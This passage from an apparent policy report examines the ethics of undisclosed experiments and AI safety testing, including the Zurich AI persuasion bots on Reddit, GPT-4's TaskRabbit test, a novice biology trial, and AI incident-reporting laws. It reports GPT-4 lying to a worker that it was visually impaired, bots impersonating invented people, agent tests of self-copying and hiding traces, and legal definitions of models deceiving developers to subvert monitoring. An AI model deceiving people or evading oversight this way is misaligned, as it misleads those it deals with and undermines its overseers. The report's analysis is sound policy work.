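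The Linux Foundation demanded a complete list of the deceptive patches and the withdrawal of the resulting paper. The researchers apologised. A few days later, they published a summary of what they had done, more than eight months after they sent the first patch. The University of Minnesota's computer science and engineering department apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) for the extra work caused by its "inappropriately designed" project.

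### AI commenters on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion from November 2024 to March 2025 on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025) in the *Washington Post*. The researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

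One language model read a person's old posts to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models used these details to write a personalised argument. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was not harmful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes their instructions to the profiling model, in which they falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

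Zurich's ethics committee, unlike Minnesota's board, treated the people under study as participants. In April 2024 it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The researchers then broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, and a moderator said they had also broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. The forum's moderators add in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without first consulting the committee.

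The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the members on 26 April. Reddit's management had not known either. The people the bots had targeted learned of the experiment from the volunteer moderators, about a month after the researchers had been ready to disclose it. The moderators listed the accounts involved and left the remaining comments up so that members could read them in context.

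The university first replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced "formal legal demands". By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, a decision the university described as voluntary. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

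Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who sits on a Swiss national ethics commission, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants even of low risks, because people who take part in a study are providing a service. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, worried about the forum as a whole. Its members might stop believing that they were arguing with other people, and a review that considers only each participant's distress could easily miss that harm.

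### Whether notice would have ruined the results

The Zurich researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some support to this claim. It found that people are less easily persuaded by a chatbot when they know its purpose is to persuade them. But participants in the 2026 paper's experiment had given informed consent, and its researchers explained the design to them afterwards.

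People can consent to a study without knowing a fact that would spoil it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers did not tell consenting participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which participants learned at the end whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them.

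Experiments with volunteers still leave a gap, because people who know they are in a study may argue differently from people who came to a forum to defend something they believe. The Zurich researchers considered the lack of field experiments unacceptable. This is the best argument for their method, and it could justify hiding the AI from individual posters for a while if the study met the other conditions for deception. But the moderators could have kept the secret, so it does not justify hiding the study from them. They wrote that they would have refused permission. Asking them would have prevented the experiment on that forum but would not have biased any result, and expecting them to refuse was not a scientific reason to avoid asking.

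A notice to everyone in the Facebook study would have reached the control groups too, so it need not have biased the comparison. But it might have made users more self-conscious about what they wrote, which could have hidden an effect of a tenth of a percentage point. That was a reason to delay the notice until the experiment ended on 18 January 2012, but not to withhold it after that.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the maintainer who reviews a patch, since anyone who knows that it contains a flaw will reject it. But the Minnesota researchers could have asked the project's leaders to approve a test without warning the reviewers, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing e-mails.

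### Permission, general consent, simulation and debriefing

*The Menlo Report* suggests that network and platform owners may be able to consent for their users when researchers cannot practicably ask each one. This gives the decision to somebody who knows the community and can refuse. The r/changemyview moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and have often done so. But volunteer moderators have no clear authority to accept a risk for 3.8 million people, and a platform could use a veto to block research that might embarrass it. A platform's permission is also no safeguard when the platform itself runs the experiment, as Facebook did. An outside ethics board should therefore review a deceptive study even when the administrators agree to it.

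Communities can also consent in advance to some kinds of research. After the Minnesota affair, the Linux advisory board recommended writing a guide to good practice with researchers' help, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. The Linux guidelines now state that kernel developers consent to researchers contacting them with good-faith contributions. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) relied on this consent to send developers fixes for 32 possible flaws and report whether the developers accepted them. The consent would not cover deliberately harmful patches.

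Consent to deception is harder to obtain. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok to suggest asking forum members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, without saying when, but expected most to refuse. A platform could instead recruit volunteers who agree to an undisclosed test at some point in the following year. Unlike Facebook's terms, this agreement would be specific enough for people to refuse. The volunteers might be a little more wary than other users, but after several months few would be thinking about the test.

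Researchers can use simulations to avoid experimenting on a live community. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions, a design the moderators cited as more ethical. But old discussions cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) instead presented consenting participants with an invented city and flood barrier, and instructed an AI assistant to argue that experts had exaggerated the risk. The researchers did not reveal this instruction even afterwards, reasoning that it targeted no real belief. The risk was low, but a short explanation at the end would have taken almost no effort.

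Debriefing matters more when the false claims concern the real world. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to mislead had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. The Zurich researchers knew the account of each person their bots had answered, so they could have sent each one a private message. To reach people who only read the comments, they would also have needed to post a public correction beneath each comment.

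## Dangerous-capability tests at AI companies and what the companies promised to disclose, 2023 to 2026

Dangerous-capability testers study the AI itself, unlike the Zurich researchers, who used AI to study people. Outsiders become involved only if the model contacts them or reaches something they own. AI companies usually run these tests before they release a model, and sometimes bring in outside testers. The four main kinds of test put very different people at risk.

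### How the tests work

The simplest kind of test is a question set, in which testers give the model questions written by experts and mark its answers. In biology, well-known sets cover laboratory knowledge and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such sets do not show whether somebody could carry out the work by hand. Question sets are also the safest kind of test for bystanders, because the model only produces text. The main danger is that a file of correct answers leaks.

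In a simulated network attack, testers build a practice network with weaknesses in it and see how far the model can break in. Early models were too weak for these tests to pose much risk. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI to test GPT-4 found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. If the practice network has a route to the internet, a more capable model could reach real computers and put their owners at risk.

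A novice trial measures whether people with little training do better at a dangerous kind of task with AI help. In some trials the participants only write a plan, while in others they work in a laboratory, where an accident could hurt them, the staff or the neighbours. Participants may also leave with new skills.

In an agent test, a program carries out the model's instructions on a computer and returns the results, and the model then gives its next instruction. This lets the model browse websites, run code, send messages and spend money. For GPT-4, the tasks included setting up another AI model on a new server, hiding its traces on the server it was using, and sending a deceptive message to a particular person. An agent test can affect anyone the model contacts and any service it uses, even when the test goes exactly as planned.

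### Why testers remove the safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add software that blocks harmful answers. When a model refuses, testers cannot tell whether it could have done what it was asked. They therefore often use a version that refuses few or no requests, which some companies have to create specially.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the version without safeguards matters even if the public never gets it. Users find wordings that get round the safeguards. Customers allowed to train a model further can remove its refusals, sometimes without much difficulty. Thieves or insiders could also steal the model and run it without the company's controls. Tests with the safeguards on are still useful, but they give only a minimum estimate of the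 possible harm, because someone may later find a new way round the safeguards.

These are good reasons to test without safeguards, but the sandbox then becomes bystanders' main protection. The Green Run at Hanford likewise went ahead without the usual scrubbers. A model under test can be more dangerous to outsiders than the product the company later sells, but most of the companies' disclosure promises concerned the product.

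### The worker hired in the GPT-4 test

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's preliminary finding was that it could not, but one example in the system card attracted far more attention.

The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model had been prompted to reason out loud, and wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it was a person with a vision impairment.

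*The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account that ARC Evals published later, shows that people had a larger part in the deception than the system card suggests. The testers gave the model a false name, Mary Brown, a TaskRabbit account and a debit card. The model could not yet use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described the results to it. When it got stuck, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. A person was therefore relaying the conversation when the worker asked the question, and could have withheld the false answer.

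The harm was small. The worker got the agreed fee, a tip and a five-star review. The last puzzle expired before the model could use the solution, and the researcher ended the test rather than bother the worker again. ARC Evals does not mention anyone telling the worker what had happened. The AI Incident Database, a public log of harm from AI, lists the worker as the party harmed in its entry *TaskRabbit worker*.

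Ordinary research ethics rules probably did not protect the worker, because the testers could say that they were studying the model rather than the worker. But the worker had asked directly whether the customer was a machine and was given a false answer. Once the job was over, the testers had no remaining reason for secrecy and could have explained through the chat window.

The system card made the exchange public, but the worker could have learned of it only by coming across the story and recognising the conversation.

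### The novice trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

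Participants worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Four people with AI help did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The trial was also less able to detect an effect than its organisers had planned, because they had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. There were signs of a modest benefit from AI: 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and more of the AI group reached almost every intermediate step. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible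 range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. These results are decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices like these, but little evidence about newer models or more skilled users.

The trial's disclosure is more reassuring. Advarra, a company that runs institutional review boards, approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent, completed safety training and could leave without penalty. An institutional biosafety committee also approved the protocol, and safety officers watched the work, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The organisers chose low-risk materials, including a virus that does not cause disease.

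Private organisations paid for the trial, so the federal rules on human subjects may not have required the ethics review. Cambridge's rules apply regardless of who pays. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), which succeeded the 1977 ordinance, requires anyone who uses recombinant DNA in the city to have a permit. It still requires a community representative on each biosafety committee. Permit holders must send the city the minutes of every committee meeting and report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. If a release could seriously endanger employees or the public, they must report it immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.

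New applicants must also present their plans to the city's own biosafety committee, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*. Active Site also used the name Panoplia Laboratories, and the donation pages *Panoplia Laboratories* and *Active Site* give the same tax number. According to the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 15 May, two of the trial's authors were due to request a permit as Panoplia Laboratories for a laboratory at 40 Erie Street, at a meeting the public could watch online. The committee's October *Agenda* (2025) lists a visit to the premises on 17 June, nine days before the trial began. The trial almost certainly used this laboratory, although neither agenda records the city's decision on the permit.

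Neighbours therefore could have learned about the laboratory six weeks in advance, far more notice than the TaskRabbit worker got. But the May agenda described only a request for a biosafety level 2 permit. A resident who read it would not have known that scores of beginners would work there without technical instruction, or that they would use AI models with their safety filters off. Those who attended the presentation may have learned this.

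These older rules covered the trial because it used human volunteers and recombinant DNA. They would have applied equally if the participants had used textbooks. If the testers had asked the same unfiltered models the same biology questions without volunteers or cells, neither the review board nor the city would have had reason to review the test.

The rules also did little to address the risk that participants, or readers of the published results, would learn something dangerous. The organisers therefore set up an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so the industry had a say in the decision, but the trial's unflattering comparison of the models with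 a web search was still published.

### What the companies promised

In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House they would report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recount in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. System cards became the usual way to do this. OpenAI, for example, says in its *GPT-4o System Card* that it published the card in line with those commitments.

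In May 2024, sixteen companies made broader promises at an international summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. The main promises made before mid-2026 were as follows.

| Promise | Audience | Timing | Tests on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The public | When a company released a significant new model | Not unless the model was later released |
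| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies such as home governments | Frameworks due by the next summit, in February 2025; no deadline for test results | Companies agreed to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training, but not to report each test |
| System cards | Anyone who reads them | Usually on release | Often describe tests on earlier versions, but only afterwards |
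| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | The public | With major releases | Requires tests of some agents used only inside the company, but ties publication to release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Government authorities | If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company has not controlled | Could apply before release, but Google says only that it "aims" to share information |
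| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | The public, with some material withheld | Periodic risk reports | Can cover models in use only inside the company |

The Seoul promise had a wide exception. Companies could withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company decided for itself when the exception applied. The promises were voluntary, and binding duties to report came only with the laws described in the next section.

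None of the promises in the table committed a developer to notifying people or companies affected by a test. A developer could have kept all of them without telling the worker on TaskRabbit about the test.

Even the companies' public reports varied in what they disclosed. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' practice in early 2025, they found that few reported results with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so in some detail for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but didn't define "low" and published no matching results for the version it sold. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying that the company had detected no meaningful help to malicious people. DeepSeek's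 report on its V3 model contained no safety tests. Some of these companies have since published more, so the review may not describe their current practice, but it is evidence of how loosely they could read their promises.

The deeper problem is that disclosure is tied to release. METR, the organisation that ARC's testing team became, argues that a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. A company that announces the model only on release will already have exposed the public to these risks without people knowing. METR says disclosure at release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but it compares powerful AI with research on dangerous pathogens, where society requires strong precautions long before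 there is any product. It asks companies to disclose how they will handle dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, and to protect employees who report that the company is breaking its own policy.

The comparison with pathogens is fair when it comes to precautions, but an AI model that can only answer questions is much less dangerous to neighbours than a virus. The comparison is closer when testers give the model tools and a possible route to the internet.

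### Proposals for fuller reporting

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report in confidence to governments, other developers and independent experts. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and planned training. The other two groups would receive only safety-related information: test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and incidents, including near misses. Developers would have to submit their own reports to receive those of other companies.

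Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give approved government bodies their test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. Either set can mislead when read alone. For example, a regulator who sees only that a model reliably refuses to help with a weapon cannot tell whether it would be able to help without the safeguards. If it would not, the company can probably release it safely, even in a form that lets users remove the refusals. If it would, only the refusals prevent it from helping, and the company must guard the model closely against theft and tampering.

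The most obvious of the companies' objections is that reports could give their trade secrets to competitors. Sending the commercially sensitive part only to governments answers most of this objection, and an incident report can describe what the model did without explaining how the company built it. As Kolt and colleagues admit, safety information can't always be separated from commercially sensitive information, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful.

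The more serious objection is that a detailed report on what a model can do with its safeguards off could help criminals, whether it is published or stolen from a government office. When the details are too dangerous to publish, Bowen and colleagues would let companies tell the public only whether a model had crossed a defined threshold, and give the full methods and results to government. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from thieves, and suggests that companies may delay an announcement, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. Both proposals are sensible, but they depend on governments whose staff can protect and understand the reports. If a government can do neither, mandatory reports give thieves a new target and bring little benefit.

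A duty to report bad results may also discourage companies from looking for them. Pathogen laboratories had a similar incentive not to check their stocks. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports, removing company names from the versions that competitors see, and punishing companies that deliberately misreport. The liability protection should not stop outsiders harmed in a test from claiming compensation, or companies could report to the government to avoid compensating the people they had injured.

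Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that companies have less to fear from records than they suppose. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and following industry custom is not always a defence. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. On this view, good records of safety work during development would help a careful company defend itself but not a careless one, which may explain some of the companies' reluctance.

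Neither reporting scheme provides for notifying bystanders. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report incidents such as a model breaking into a network without permission, but the reports would go to governments, experts and rival companies, not to the network's owner. The two main objections to disclosure hardly apply to notifying the owner, because an incident notice doesn't reveal training methods or explain how to build a weapon. A notice also costs little to send, and a court that followed the reasoning in the tugboat case could count that against a company that had stayed silent.

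## The first laws requiring AI developers to report risks and incidents, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states replaced some of AI companies' voluntary promises with legal duties. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a more ambitious bill. The state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill.

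New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought the act closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats all three state laws as versions of one template.

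The state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, face penalties for failing to report an incident. The AI Act's strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

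| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Starting date | Does it reach a model still under test? | Must anyone tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Yes | No |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unclear before the model's first release | No |
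| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | Yes, except in academic research at New York universities | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same test | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; published safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes | No |

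All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

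- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, where this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Deception by a frontier model, which "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. It counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

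A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

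New York and Illinois use almost exactly the same definitions, so all three laws leave out most of the harm that a runaway test is likely to do. Suppose a model under test gets out of its sandbox and erases a small manufacturer's order book. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is far below $1 billion. The developer has to report the escape only if the model also deceived the developer, not just the manufacturer, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Physical injury is a reasonable trigger for calling the police within 24 hours, but software mostly harms outsiders by destroying data, stealing it or costing them money, so injury is a poor main trigger for rules about software.

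The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. Testers sometimes tempt a model to deceive them, and a report each time it did so would overwhelm the state. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer cannot rely on the exception, although it could still argue that the deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The exception also does not apply to the other three kinds of incident, so the developer must report an injury even if it happens during a test.

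SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving any of its frontier models, whether or not it has released them, and the state's form has to ask whether the incident arose from internal use. A developer must also publish a transparency report about each new model, but only if it deploys the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can give an outside tester a model with its safeguards off without publishing a transparency report. Illinois's version of this exception also covers "researching" a model.

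Outside testers have no reporting duty of their own unless they are also frontier developers. If an evaluator notices the harm first during a test, California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers it. A contract could require the evaluator to tell the developer immediately, but none of the state laws requires such a clause.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not have to tell the victim of an incident, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary, but this will be anonymised, so a company that had suffered an unexplained break-in could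 not use it to find out who was responsible.

The legislature justified this secrecy by saying that reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That may be a good reason to keep the reports from the public, but it doesn't justify not telling the owner of a damaged computer what damaged it.

SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A secret federal test like the 1950 release over San Francisco might therefore go unreported to the state.

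### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to report on risks before anything goes wrong. Every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This partly addresses METR's complaint that companies tied disclosure to model releases.

The duty has several weaknesses. The state gets only a summary of the assessment. The developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. SB 53 also does not define "internal use", so a developer could argue that a capability test is part of building a model and not a use of it. That reading seems strained, because the published safety framework that each large developer must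 follow has to address models that get round oversight inside the company. Defining the term would be an easy way to avoid the dispute.

Even a complete summary would not give advance notice of a test. It need not include a date, describe the sandbox or identify the outside systems that a model could reach, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a test that worries its officials. They must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know. A regulator could still use the summaries to ask better questions. A company that told the state its internal risks were low, knowing they were not, could violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

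### What New York and Illinois changed

New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but when those deadlines start matters more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Texas A&M had argued that it needed to report only confirmed infections among its laboratory workers. A developer in New York could not use the same argument to wait until its own investigation ended.

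New York's RAISE Act also has an explicit research exemption, which covers the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a state research consortium. Unlike the exemption in the 1976 chemical law, it does not require researchers to warn anyone. Its effect is probably small for now, because few universities could pay to train a model above the computing threshold. If a university tests a company's model, the company still has to report any critical safety incident. The exemption will matter more if the cost of training falls or universities share larger computers.

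The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is distinctive in requiring a yearly audit, starting in 2028. Large developers must hire an independent auditor, give it unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and risk summaries, but incident reporting is in another section. The auditor will therefore see how a company says it handles incidents but does not have to check whether it reported each one.

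Cities can do little to fill the gaps. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and in Illinois only the state may regulate frontier models. This spares companies from dealing with dozens of councils, but it prevents local experiments like Cambridge's 1977 ordinance on gene splicing.

### Research and testing under the AI Act

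Article 2 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law, but the exemption does not require testers to warn staff, neighbours or a regulator.

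A dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model appears to fit the second exclusion, which covers work before release. But guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and companies that sign the code of practice promise to report serious incidents throughout that life cycle. A company that has signed would therefore find it hard to justify hiding an incident that happened before release, though one that hasn't could still cite the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't apply to tests on a model already on sale.

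The second exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Act lays down a procedure for such tests in Articles 60 and 61, but only for certain high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a place at a school. The tester must meet these conditions, among others:

- It sends a plan to the national market surveillance authority and gets its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the tester may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer.
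- It registers the test in an EU database.
- It finishes within six months, which it can extend by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- It makes sure that people can reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- It gets informed consent from each subject beforehand.

The tester must tell subjects what the test is for, how long it will last, how to have a decision reversed, and that they may refuse or leave at any time, and must give them a copy of the dated consent record. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' data afterwards. If a serious incident occurs, the tester must report it to the national authority and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

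These rules are much closer to medical research ethics than anything in the state laws, but they leave the same long-standing gap. A "subject" is a person who participates in the test, so someone the test harms by accident has no right to be asked or told. Registration doesn't help that person either, because only the authorities can see the entry unless the tester agrees to publish it.

The list of high-risk uses leaves out many tests that involve the public. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. The model lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A similar trial at a newspaper in Paris would take place in real-world conditions, but the consent and registration rules would not apply because running a shop is not a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues find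 that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The main duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion still applies when a test leaves its sandbox by accident. Outsiders then face the same danger as in a deliberate outdoor trial. But under the Act's definition, the test probably still counts as a laboratory test and remains excluded, because the tester never meant to try the system in the real world for its intended purpose. A better rule would end the exclusion as soon as a test reached an outsider's property, whatever the tester had planned.

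### The code's deadlines for each type of harm

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". It gives no number of days. The figures come from a code of practice that independent experts drew up, and its chapter on these models is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose to follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that follow it must send a first report within the following times of learning that their model was, or probably was, involved:

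| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

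Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, which makes sense because a breach can spread between networks while officials wait. The code is also much better suited to AI tests than SB 53, because it covers serious damage to property and computer systems even when nobody is hurt. The incident involving the manufacturer's missing order book might qualify, depending on the meaning of "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk systems, not this duty.

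A report under the code must describe the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the affected parties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must therefore identify the people its model harmed and tell the AI Office, but it does not have to tell the victims.

Companies may hesitate to report if they think a report will count against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. The code requires much less for near misses. A company has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office would then usually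 learn of it through a revised safety document. The decision is therefore left to the company, which has the most to lose from disclosure, and other developers get no warning when a sandbox nearly fails.

### Whistleblowers and warnings to staff

SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can take concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A developer may not punish them for doing so, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

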